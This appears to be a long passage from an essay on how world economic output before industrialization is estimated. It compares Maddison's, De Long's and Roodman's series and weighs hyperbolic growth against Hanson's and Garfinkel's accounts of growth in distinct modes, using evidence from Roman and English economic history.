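Ancient GWP figures also depend on an estimate of income per person, which is close to an assumption for any year before 1500. For 1 CE, a population of 170 million and an average income of $467 a year, in 1990 dollars, give a GWP of about $79 billion.

Over the whole period before industrialization, errors in the income estimates have a limited effect, because population growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the doublings in Roodman's GWP series. Over a few centuries, though, the choice of income estimates can determine whether growth looks steady or sharply accelerating.

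The background note for *What We Owe the Future* found only two estimates of long-run world output that came close to best practice, one by Angus Maddison and one by the economist Bradford De Long.

### Maddison's $400

Maddison published world totals for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and more recent dates. In his notes to the tables, on the page for the OECD's *The World Economy*, he warns that before 1820 "the documentation is weaker and the element of conjecture bigger". According to the OECD's *World Population, GDP and GDP Per Capita Before 1820*, he had first gone back to 1500 mainly to emphasise how dramatically growth accelerated afterwards.

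Maddison started from the earliest date with real output data and worked back towards a subsistence income of $400 a year, using figures for urbanization or the share of workers in farming where he had them. The economic historian Gregory Clark, reviewing Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, called the results before 1820 "fictions". Of the 27 incomes Maddison gives for countries and regions in 1000 CE, 26 lie between $400 and $450. His incomes for Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland all grow at exactly 0.170% a year from 1500 to 1820.

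Clark also thought $400 was far too low. At 1990 American prices, it buys about 0.7 kg of bread a day and nothing else. Anthropologists have found that modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators eat a median of 2,340 kilocalories a day, much of it meat, and Clark valued that food alone at twice Maddison's subsistence income or more. Skeletons also suggest that the figure is too low. Men in societies from 1000 CE and earlier had a median height of 166 cm, against 168 cm in England around 1820, where Maddison's income estimate is more than four times as high.

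Clark notes that if Maddison had set subsistence at $700, his figures would show no growth in income per person from 1 CE to 1820. That would contradict Maddison's account of western Europe's slow rise before industrialization, but it would barely weaken a hyperbolic fit. Estimated growth in world output over those centuries would fall from 0.12% to about 0.10% a year, and estimated growth after 1820 would not change.

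### What the Maddison Project has changed

Colleagues of Maddison started the Maddison Project in 2010 to continue his work. The latest release, the *Maddison Project Database 2023* by Bolt and van Zanden (2024), covers 169 countries and runs to 2022. Maddison's original dataset had 158 observations from before 1820, and the new one has close to 2,800. Part of the increase comes from including annual figures where earlier versions had one for every half-century.

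Most of these early figures come from an "indirect method", which estimates output from wages and urbanization. A long extract from the project's paper, on Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* page, names only three early cases where tax records allow a proper estimate: England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514. The project's researchers think the estimates are becoming more robust as studies accumulate.

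However, the project's regional figures begin in 1820, so it has no new world total for any earlier year. For those years, Our World in Data's world series uses growth rates from Maddison's last database, compiled in 2010. The first 1,800 years of a chart that runs to 2024 are therefore still based on Maddison's conjectures.

The University of Groningen's release announcement, *The Maddison Project* (2024), describes pockets of growth before 1820, with the world economy accelerating only after that year. The new early evidence behind this covers 13 countries. It can show that income grew little there, but total output also depends on population, which was growing faster well before 1820.

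### De Long's million years

De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, took his populations from Kremer and his incomes from 1820 onwards from Maddison. To go further back he ran the Malthusian argument in reverse, inferring income from the speed of population growth. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied this relationship to the previous million years. His early figures follow a simple rule:

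income = $340 + $1,165 × (population growth in % a year)

De Long's estimate of average income in 1 CE is $404, based on average population growth of 0.055% a year in the surrounding centuries. His lowest estimate is $331, for 1300 CE, when Kremer's population figures stagnate. That is slightly less than his estimate for a million years earlier.

De Long also made an optional adjustment for new goods. The economist William Nordhaus had argued that standard measures grossly understate growth since 1800 by ignoring new kinds of products. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800. In some models of growth, real output is purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by an extra factor of four.

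This adjustment lowers income in 10,000 BCE from $344 to $93 and raises average GWP growth between 1800 and 2000 from 2.1% a year to 2.8%. It leaves every growth rate before 1800 unchanged, so it adds an acceleration at 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was under way. AI Impacts used the version without the adjustment. When De Long reprinted the paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

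### Why Roodman built his own series

Roodman rejected both of De Long's steps. The link between income and population growth comes from a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian regime, and he doubted that it could be extended to a period when that regime held. Some of the data behind the link were also filled in. He agreed that the standard measures miss improvements in quality and variety, but they seemed to miss such improvements in the thousand years before 1800 too. Since he could not put a number on those gains, he left them all out.

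In their place he used Maldison's world incomes for 1 CE, 1000 CE and 1500 CE onwards, with some updates for western Europe, and $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between those dates, he assumed that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. Before 1 CE, a tenfold rise in population therefore raises income by about 10%. For 1000 BCE, with 50 million people, this gives an income of about $440 and a GWP of about $22 billion.

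The rule also gives some odd results. Historians think income in Europe rose after the Black Death. Roodman's estimate of world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, because population fell too, and he acknowledged that his method may understate such effects. De Long's estimate rises from $331 to $476, as expected, but a 44% rise for the whole world is hard to believe.

De Long and Maddison also disagree about whether income per person rose or fell over the first millennium. The growth rates in this table combine De Long's or Maddison's income estimates with Kremer's population estimates.

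| | Income in 1 CE | Income in 1000 | Income in 1500 | GWP growth, 1–1000 | GWP growth, 1000–1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Long | $404 | $494 | $512 | 0.065% a year | 0.10% a year |
| Maddison | $467 | $453 | $566 | 0.041% a year | 0.14% a year |

Growth becomes about 1.6 times as fast after 1000 with De Long's incomes, and 3.4 times as fast with Maddison's. Comparing the rise in the growth rate with the rise in average GWP gives a rough scale exponent B of 0.8 for De Long and 2.2 for Maddison, even though the population figures are identical. Neither estimate is reliable, but the gap between them shows how little we can learn about B from these fifteen centuries.

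### How much did a Roman earn?

The early Roman Empire is among the best-studied ancient economies, but the evidence is still thin. Milanovic (2019), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, traces almost all estimates of Roman income to a single calculation that the economist Raymond Goldsmith published in 1984.

Goldsmith assumed that the average person ate about 250 kg of wheat a year, at 3 sesterces per modius (a measure of roughly 6.6 kg), which comes to 112 sesterces. He raised this to 130 to include other grains and to 200 to include other food, added 75% for other household spending, and added 30 sesterces for government and investment. The result is 380 sesterces, or 3.4 times the value of the wheat, so any error in the wheat price carries through to the total.

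The price comes from Tacitus, who reports that Nero cut the price of grain in the city of Rome to 3 sesterces after the fire of 64 CE. Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, point out that nobody knows how this compared with normal prices in Rome, let alone elsewhere. In Egypt, the only province with a series of recorded prices, wheat cost a little under 2 sesterces. Flour prices, probably from Rome, imply a wheat price of 6 to 8 sesterces.

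| Estimate | Wheat price (sesterces per kg) | Income per person (sesterces) | Income per person (kg of wheat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | 0.46 | 225 | 491 |
| Temin | 0.27 | 166 | 614 |
| Scheidel and Friesen | 0.38 | 260 | 680 |
| Goldsmith, Maddison | 0.44 | 380 | 843 |

The historian Keith Hopkins estimated Roman incomes by starting from bare subsistence and adding about half. The economist Peter Temin used Goldsmith's method with Egyptian prices and less wheat. Total output is even more uncertain because estimates of the empire's population range from 40 to 100 million. Lo Cascio and Malanima (2011), in *Ancient and Pre-Modern Economies*, calculate that the highest combination of income and population gives a total output 5.7 times that of the lowest.

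Scheidel and Friesen call their work "controlled conjecture", controlled partly by comparison with better-documented societies. In most preindustrial economies, average income was between 1.3 and 1.9 times subsistence, so they expected something similar for Rome. Scheidel (2022), in *Roman economic performance and inequality*, later ran a simulation with a range for every input and got a total of $81–122 billion in 2011 dollars. That is much narrower than a 5.7-fold gap, but his upper limit for income, $1,700 a head, is roughly that of seventeenth-century France. He argued that anyone who proposes a richer Rome has to explain where the extra output came from.

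Although this is a sensible way to estimate Roman income, it is poorly suited to finding out whether income rose between Rome and early modern Europe, because the estimate is based on the assumption that the Romans were no richer than the French. Lo Cascio and Malanima, who think Roman incomes matched those of later agrarian economies, see incomes moving in cycles within a narrow range, with no long-term rise.

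Even the range of Roman income estimates leaves a tolerable error in world output. Maddison put 44 million people in the empire, about a quarter of Kremer's world population. Raising their income from the lowest estimate in the table to the highest, measured in wheat, would raise world income by about a fifth if everyone else earned the lower amount. But the Roman estimates draw on evidence about prices and wages, however disputed, while those for most other ancient places rest only on the assumption that people lived at subsistence.

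### What is a dollar worth in 5000 BCE?

Even with better records, estimates of ancient output would depend partly on which goods are used to compare periods. Our World in Data defines an international dollar as a unit that should buy the same quantity and quality of goods in any place and at any date. But Romans could not buy antibiotics at any price, so the comparison has to use goods that existed in both periods.

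Scheidel and Friesen converted 680 kg of wheat into about $700 by setting subsistence, 390 kg, equal to Maddison's $400. If subsistence is set at $350, as other scholars have proposed, the same wheat is worth $610. It would be worth about $1,050 if priced as bread at Clark's 1990 figure of $1.55 a kilogram, and far less if priced as raw grain. None of these figures is a mistake, because grain, bread and labour had different relative prices in the two periods, so there is no single rate of exchange between the periods.

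By Clark's valuation of hunter-gatherers' food, people in 10,000 BCE may have eaten enough meat to put their income at $800 a year. They would then have been richer than the average farmer of 1 CE, and income would have fallen while population grew 40-fold. GWP would have grown by 0.032% a year over those ten thousand years instead of 0.039%, which would make the later acceleration slightly larger.

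Economists usually fix the relative prices of one recent year and apply them to the past. Emanuele Felice, whose criticism appears in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* (2016), objects that this treats differences in living costs between countries as unchanged over centuries or even millennia. The choice of year also affects the estimates. When the Maddison Project tried 2011 prices with China's official growth rates, Chinese incomes from 1890 to the early 1950s came out below subsistence. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) kept 1990 prices for the earlier history and used 2011 prices only after 1990.

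New goods make the problem worse. De Long remarked that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but lose the right to buy anything invented since 1800, and that Maddison's measure would show no loss. The size of that loss depends on what a person wants, so it can't be found in historical records. De Long's two estimates for 10,000 BCE, $93 and $344, describe the same way of life and differ only in how they account for new goods.

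Measuring output as y^k instead of y, for a positive constant k, would change the exponent from B to B/k but would not change the explosion date, because y^k becomes infinite when y does. De Long's adjustment does not have this form, because it changes growth only after 1800.

### Testing the fit against bad data

Roodman checked how much errors in the data could change his results. He multiplied every GWP figure by e^(−h) and refitted the model, then did the same with e^h. Here h is HYDE's margin of error, which falls from 1 for 10,000 BCE to 0.01 for recent years. GWP in 10,000 BCE, normally $1.6 billion, becomes $0.6 billion in the first test and $4.3 billion in the second. He also fitted the model to De Long's series, which ends in 2000, and ended his own series in the same year for comparison.

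| Data | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's series to 2019 | 0.552 | 2047 |
| The same, with the past scaled down | 0.492 | 2050 |
| The same, with the past scaled up | 0.616 | 2043 |
| Roodman's series to 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| De Long's series to 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |

If the ancient economy was smaller, the same rise in the growth rate is spread over a larger rise in output, so B falls, but the date at which the model explodes hardly changes. Switching to De Long's data has a larger effect. It moves the date nine years earlier, from 2031 to 2022, which is still early in the twenty-first century.

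The largest change in the table comes from adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 to Roodman's series, which delays the explosion by 16 years, from 2031 to 2047. These two recent and fairly accurate observations shift the date more than multiplying or dividing the output of 10,000 BCE by 2.7.

These are mild tests of whether growth accelerated, because h changes gradually, so neighbouring figures move together and the curve keeps its shape. Growth speeds up in the original data and in both scaled versions. In Roodman's data, GWP grew by about 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.095% a year from then to 1700. Scaling the past down changes these rates to 0.042% and 0.124%, and scaling it up changes them to 0.037% and 0.065%.

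An error at a single date can change the results much more, and the population of 1 CE matters as much here as it did in the population series. If it was 255 million instead of 170 million, the growth rate of GWP is almost constant, averaging 0.043% a year before 1 CE and 0.047% from then to 1500. A full test would repeatedly draw a separate error for each date and refit the model. The explosion date would probably stay about the same in this test too, but the evidence that growth was already accelerating before 1500 might disappear.

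Rescaling also cannot reveal an error that comes from the compiler's own theory of growth. De Long calculated income from population growth, so in his series a fast-growing population makes the economy larger by construction. Some of the link between size and growth that a model estimates from his series will therefore come from his own assumption. Roodman's interpolation is a milder case. It makes income rise with population between his fixed dates before 1 CE, so his GWP figures for those dates contain no evidence about income beyond the two end points, which are Maddison's estimate for 1 CE and the assumed $400.

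## Did growth speed up smoothly or in a few jumps?

Although ancient data are poor, growth was clearly very slow before farming, faster in the farming era and far faster after 1500. A hyperbola represents this as one continuous acceleration. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead divides history into long periods that each have a constant growth rate, with jumps between them. Ben Garfinkel thinks economies began to grow in a new way around the Industrial Revolution and finds no good evidence that growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before that.

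### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BCE to 2000. Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output, and not just population, over such a long period. Most of the estimates are De Long's. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced Deevey's population figures with about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

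He first added up four exponentials:

Y = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + c₃·2^(t/D₃) + c₄·2^(t/D₄)

Each D is a doubling time, and each c sets the size of its term. A term that starts out tiny can still overtake the others if it doubles faster. While one term is much larger than the rest, total output grows at that term's rate. Hanson calls such a period a growth mode.

The best fit included a term with a 58-year doubling time that didn't correspond to any recognizable kind of economy. Its job was to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. Hanson therefore tried a different way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

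Y = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, Y is the sum of x and y. The growth rate of Y is an average of the growth rates of x and y, weighted in proportion to x^a and y^a. The larger a is, the faster the weight shifts to the new way of producing. Hanson interprets a large a as a sign that the new way replaces the old one, and a small a as a sign that each helps the other.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
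|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions have eight parameters. The sum has a size and a doubling time for each of four terms, while the CES version has a size and a doubling time for each of three terms, plus two values of a. The estimates of a are 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these estimates, the weight of farming in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is short compared with the hunting mode's doubling time. The weight of industry takes about 430 years to rise as much, from around 1800 to around 2230.

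In Hanson's preferred version, growth rises over more than four centuries rather than jumping suddenly at the Industrial Revolution, and the industrial mode doesn't become the larger one until 2020. This version implies growth of about 5.7% in that year, on its way to 11.6%. Growth in Roodman's series was 2.9% in 2019.

Part of that gap comes from the data. Output rises 37-fold between 1900 and 2000 in Hanson's series, but only 13-fold between 1913 and 2000 in Roodman's, so Hanson's figures seem to include De Long's adjustment for new goods. That adjustment makes the industrial era look more like a separate mode, but it adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year to average growth, so it can't account for the whole gap.

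Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum, 1.7% for the CES version and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. These seem to be percentages of the logarithm of output, because De Long's income estimate alone rises by 44% between 1300 and 1400, and no smooth curve could stay within 2% of output itself.

The evidence for a constant growth rate within each mode is weakest for hunting. Hanson's three earliest population figures imply doubling times of about 220,000 years and then about 250,000, so they show no acceleration. But three very uncertain figures are weak evidence about growth over two million years. One of them, 10,000, comes from genetic data, and a commenter on Garfinkel's essay warned that genetic estimates of population size can fall sharply while the number of people rises.

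Growth may not be exponential within the industrial mode either. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by steady amounts rather than steady percentages. If so, percentage growth in productivity slows between jumps. Garfinkel mentions a similar possibility, that growth declines within each era until a breakthrough lets it surge again.

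### A next mode that doubles every two weeks

Hanson suggested that a new growth mode may need an economy of some minimum size, or that a larger economy makes more attempts at finding a new mode. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy, as it does in hyperbolic growth, but in steps. He also asked what would happen if the next step were like the earlier ones.

In the CES version, farming shortened the doubling time about 246-fold, and industry shortened it about 144-fold. Hanson also compared hunting with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled roughly every 34 million years, and got a factor of about 152. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these three factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

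The date of the next mode is much harder to estimate. If output doubles as many times in the industrial mode as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson tried another method, counting how many times each term doubled while it was the largest, and got 2067, 2075 and 2120. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

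The projection is only weakly supported because it extends a pattern from two economic transitions and one biological one. The estimated speed also depends on the choice of model, as the four-term sum gives doubling times from about three weeks to four years. When Hanson refitted the sum and the CES version using only data up to 1900, the sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry in 2060.

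### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

*Does economic history point toward a singularity* makes a more modest claim than Hanson's paper. Garfinkel doesn't need growth before industrialization to have been exponential. He thinks it most likely that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit on how fast an economy could grow. In this account, some barrier then fell or a new feedback loop began, and growth moved to a higher level over a few centuries.

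Garfinkel's statistical evidence is the regression on population up to 1700, which gives a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. This rules out strict proportionality (B = 1) but does little to rule out acceleration. The range includes B = 0, which would mean no acceleration, but also B = 0.5, which would mean that the growth rate rose about twelvefold as population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. Garfinkel also found that an exponential fits the figures from 5000 BCE until shortly before the Industrial Revolution better than a hyperbola with B = 1, but he considered the data too unreliable to conclude much from.

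Garfinkel relies more on the differences between kinds of economy. Nomadic foragers can't accumulate much capital. Farmers can, and they can also clear land, breed better crops and keep draught animals. But almost all their energy comes from plants, which they eat, burn or feed to animals. Wind and water help only in certain places, because nobody can store the power or send it elsewhere. He argues that this put a soft limit on output per person, which fossil fuels later removed.

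Coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain the faster growth from 1500 to 1800. Garfinkel attributes that growth largely to expanding trade networks and the exchange of crops with the Americas. For the faster growth of the nineteenth century, he gives the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example. Allen argues that earlier trade expansion had raised English wages, which gave people a reason to invent labour-saving machines, and that cheap coal made the machines worth running. Growth that had depended on trade could then sustain itself through invention, and it later spread to other countries.

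The Industrial Revolution was also very local. Britain produced far more than its share of the important inventions, while China, with about thirty times as many people, is usually thought to have made negligible technical progress in the same period. Modern growth rates also differ enormously between countries for reasons other than size. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for long periods. Garfinkel reasons that if bad institutions can hold back one country today, other barriers could once have held back every country.

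Christiano replied that a lead of a few centuries is noise over ten thousand years. He guessed that Roodman's model, started in 1000 CE, would leave the date of the Industrial Revolution uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years. China's population also more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which looked to him like acceleration. Garfinkel attributed that surge mainly to the same crops and to wider markets. He cited estimates that Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepted that the surge sounded like a "blip", but still thought China might well have been innovating and growing quickly again within another 500 years.

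That guess is hard to test, because industrial technology reached China from outside. The Industrial Revolution began locally, which is good evidence that population alone didn't determine where it happened. This is weaker evidence about the long-run world trend, since a hyperbola for the whole world doesn't predict which country will lead.

### Which account is simpler?

Garfinkel gave weight to economic historians, most of whom, as far as he could tell, treat the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth works. Christiano thought the historians' view was the only reason to take a series of exponentials seriously, and that it was no more reliable than the ancient data Garfinkel had rejected. Without it, he thought "growth rises continuously, with noise" was a more natural starting point than "growth is constant except for two jumps".

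He also objected that three exponentials need more parameters than a hyperbola. A model with more parameters can match more possible histories, so a good match is less impressive. Its prior probability is also spread over many combinations of dates and growth rates, most of which fit badly. Even someone who thinks the two kinds of model are equally likely should therefore give any particular set of three exponentials a lower prior probability than a particular hyperbola.

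The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule of thumb, gives a rough estimate of this penalty. Hanson's model has nine parameters, counting the size of its errors, and Roodman's has four, counting the size of its shocks. With 54 observations, five extra parameters are worthwhile only if they make the data about 20,000 times as probable. Based on Hanson's reported errors, his curves make the data more probable than the plain hyperbola does by a much larger factor than that. However, the calculation assumes independent errors, and Hanson found that his came in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The plain hyperbola is also a poor substitute for Roodman's model, in which a shock changes all later growth.

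Christiano predicted, but did not show, that Roodman's model would fit China's population record better than a series of exponentials if both allowed for noise. Roodman complained that claims in this debate about which curve fits better mean little until someone specifies how the errors behave, because any curve fits any history if the errors can take any form.

Roodman also objected that adding up exponentials describes growth without giving a mechanism for it. Taken literally, it implies that every later economy existed on a tiny scale from the beginning. An industrial sector growing at 3.2% a year, and large enough to match output in 1913 and 2019, would have produced about $4.5 million a year in 1500 and far less than a cent in 1 CE. Hanson's idea of a minimum size avoids this problem, but his equations don't include it. Garfinkel replied that growth theorists had already built models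 with such transitions, including one in which industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough.

Christiano argued that listing many differences between farming and industry also makes a jump in growth harder to explain. If seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, total growth should change gradually rather than jump. Garfinkel answered that they apparently changed together, within the same few centuries, perhaps because each helped to set off the next. He admitted that historians' accounts of this chain reaction are never very satisfying.

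Christiano found a jump at the start of farming easier to believe. If foraged food stays roughly constant while farmed food increases steadily, total food hardly increases until farming supplies a large share of it, and then growth picks up quickly.

Anton Howes suggested a view between smooth acceleration and a few jumps. In his account, each invention gives a burst of growth that fades, because a new machine helps its first users a lot and later users less, until everyone who can use it has it. Total growth looks smooth when these bursts come close together, and the economy seems to stagnate when they are far apart.

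### Is everything since 1500 one long transition?

Christiano thought the centuries after 1500 were the best evidence for continuous acceleration. The next table compares two curves to test his claim that a series of exponentials fits this period terribly. The first curve is the sum of two exponentials, a farming term that doubles every 860 years and an industrial term that grows 3.2% a year. This sum matches world output in 1500, 1913 and 2019. The second curve is a hyperbola with B = 0.55 that matches output in 1500 and 2019.

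| Period | Actual GWP growth (% a year) | Two exponentials | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.85 | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 1913–2019 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Christiano is right about the two exponentials. They show too little growth before 1820 and nearly twice the actual growth in the following half-century, because one term overtakes the other too abruptly. The hyperbola fits better up to 1870, but from then until 1913 it shows little more than half the actual growth, in line with the high percentiles Roodman found for the nineteenth century. The close match in the last row is little evidence for either curve, since both have to reach the 2019 figure.

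Garfinkel replied that he had no reason to expect two neat exponentials. If industry spread from country to country, world growth would rise in a complicated way for centuries. Estimates for 1500 to 1800 are also largely guesswork, and the arrival of American crops in the Old World was a one-off.

A sudden jump in one region's growth can look gradual in world totals. Suppose one region produces 2% of world output and its growth suddenly rises to 2% a year, while the rest of the world keeps growing at 0.1% a year. World growth is 0.14% at first, 0.33% after a century and 1.0% after two. If other regions make the same jump later, the rise takes longer still. A gradual rise in world growth after 1500 is therefore compatible with sudden changes in individual countries.

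But this defence makes Garfinkel's account harder to test. If the transition can take several centuries and follow almost any path, hardly any record since 1500 could count against it. It also matters which era the years from 1500 to 1700 belong to. Christiano pointed out that if population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would imply a rise of about 13,000-fold, which nobody believes. If the comparison stops in 1500 and population had only doubled since 1 CE, the same calculation gives a much more plausible 100-fold rise.

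Garfinkel and Christiano also weighted the centuries differently. Garfinkel's basic regression gives recent centuries no extra weight, while Christiano assumed that the waiting time for an acceleration depends on how long the economy takes to double. Output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. Counted in doublings, the last five centuries provide slightly more evidence than the previous 11,500 years.

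### What each of them conceded

The argument about B was partly a misunderstanding. Garfinkel agreed with Roodman that whether B was above 0 mattered more than whether it was 1, and that his switching between the two questions might mislead readers. He also admitted that he had never said what would count as confirmation, and proposed a test: B should not come out significantly below 0.5 when estimated from accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700 with a realistic treatment of noise.

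Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. Christiano stopped treating the population estimate for 1 CE as evidence of acceleration, but said this mostly returned him to his starting view. Garfinkel came to think that a transition and a noisy hyperbola were at least comparably plausible. Cold Takes adds that better data might show a mixture, with smooth acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

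### Six centuries of English productivity

England has unusually good records from before the Industrial Revolution. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest equation is

log wage = constant + log productivity − (slope × log population)

The slope measures how much a larger population lowers wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and got a slope of 0.70, meaning a 1% fall in population raised wages by about 0.7%. With this slope, they could remove the effect of population from wages and treat the rest as productivity.

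Wages rose enormously after the plague and fell again as the population recovered. By 1630, wages and population were almost the same as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had barely changed. After that, both could rise together. The full model estimates that productivity growth averaged zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

This doesn't fit the view that growth began with the steam engine. It is also evidence against crediting the Glorious Revolution of 1688, since the simple version has productivity rising by 34% between 1600 and 1680. But the start date is fairly uncertain. That version gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

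Bouscasse and colleagues built steps into their model, so the three periods it produces aren't evidence that growth came in steps. They allowed average growth to change twice, in 1810 and at one earlier date between 1550 and 1800. Within the middle period, the simple version of the model gives growth of 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810, which looks more like gentle acceleration than a jump.

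The size of the second step depends heavily on how the model treats land.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 (% a decade) | Middle period (% a decade) | After 1810 (% a decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital, land equally important throughout | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, land less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the last version, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, a 1% increase in land raised output by 0.54% before industrialization but by only 0.29% in 1860. Coal replaced some of the energy that had come from fields and forests, so population growth depressed wages less. In this version, much of the faster growth comes from the declining importance of land, and less from productivity.

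That supports Garfinkel's argument that escaping the limits of plant energy changed how economies grow, but it also fits Kremer's theory. If each person produces ideas at a constant rate and existing ideas neither help nor hinder new ones (ψ = 1 and φ = 0), Kremer's formula gives a B of 0.46 with the old importance of land and 0.71 with the new. This is only an illustration, because the formula assumes constant income per person, which England no longer had by 1860. Still, it shows how a feedback loop that was already speeding up growth could become stronger.

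The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 does not refute Kremer either. His world population figures for 1200 to 1500, combined with the slope from the Black Death, imply productivity growth of 0.4% a decade. The estimate for England ranges from about −1% to 2%, which is too wide to distinguish growth that slow from zero.

### Why English incomes tell a different story

The national accounts seem to show growth starting much earlier. In *English Economic Growth*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimated output directly, industry by industry, and found that income per person grew by 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700. Growth came in bursts, mainly during the Black Death crisis and in the later seventeenth century. Their book, *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), gives a lower rate of about 0.16% a year, which doubles income per person over the same period.

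Some of the difference comes from what each study measures. When plague killed half the population, the survivors had more land each, so income per person could jump without any improvement in technology. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this jump to the change in population. Yearly income may also have risen because people worked more, since some historians think they worked many more days a year in the eighteenth century than in the fourteenth. Allowing for this raises estimated productivity growth to 3% a decade from 1600 and 6% a decade from 1810, but doesn't change when growth began.

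Neither record shows growth accelerating steadily from the Middle Ages onwards. Both show substantial growth in the seventeenth century, so they do not support a single jump around 1800 either.

England's history can settle only part of the argument about world growth, because England held a tiny share of the world's people and, in Kremer's theory, the growth of ideas depends on everyone who exchanges them. English growth could have jumped while world growth rose smoothly, or the reverse. Temporary booms also make any regional record harder to interpret. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that population took more than a century to recover half its losses from a plague, so a few centuries of modest progress could keep incomes high for a long time. They think this could explain the golden ages of ancient Rome and Song China, which ended without an industrial revolution.

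### What evidence would decide between them?

The clearest test would be whether growth sped up within the farming era. Kremer's series puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500. A constant growth rate between those dates would give 231 million people in 1 CE. A smooth hyperbola would give 87 million with B = 0.5 and 29 million with B = 1. Kremer's figure for 1 CE is 170 million, which corresponds to a B of 0.2.

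HYDE's range for 1 CE, 58 to 406 million, includes the predictions of both constant growth and B = 0.5. Those predictions also depend on the starting population. With 8 million people in 10,000 BCE, they change to 253 million for constant growth and 128 million for B = 0.5. A plague or a good century could also push the total away from either curve. A convincing answer would need accurate totals for several dates across the farming era, which are unlikely to become available. Radiocarbon dates could help only if archaeologists found a reliable way to separate population growth from changes in how people lived.

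A more practical test would be to fit Roodman's model and a series of noisy exponentials to the same data, with the same allowance for measurement error and a penalty for extra parameters. Researchers could also repeat the English calculation wherever long records of wages and population survive. A worldwide acceleration would look more likely if productivity was already rising in several distant regions before 1700, while a rise only in north-western Europe would support a local transition that later spread.

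The best data cover the period since 1950, and none of the fitted equations matches them well. World growth peaked in the decades after the Second World War and then slowed. In Roodman's model and Hanson's CES version, it should still be rising. In Hanson's four-term sum, it should have levelled off at nearly 4.7% a year.

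## Why has growth fallen below the trend since the middle of the twentieth century?

World output grew faster in the quarter-century after 1950 than in any earlier period, and its growth has slowed since. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 3.4% a year from 1973 to 2019. The International Monetary Fund puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The forecast dip in 2026 follows a steep rise in oil prices, so it is weak evidence about the longer trend.

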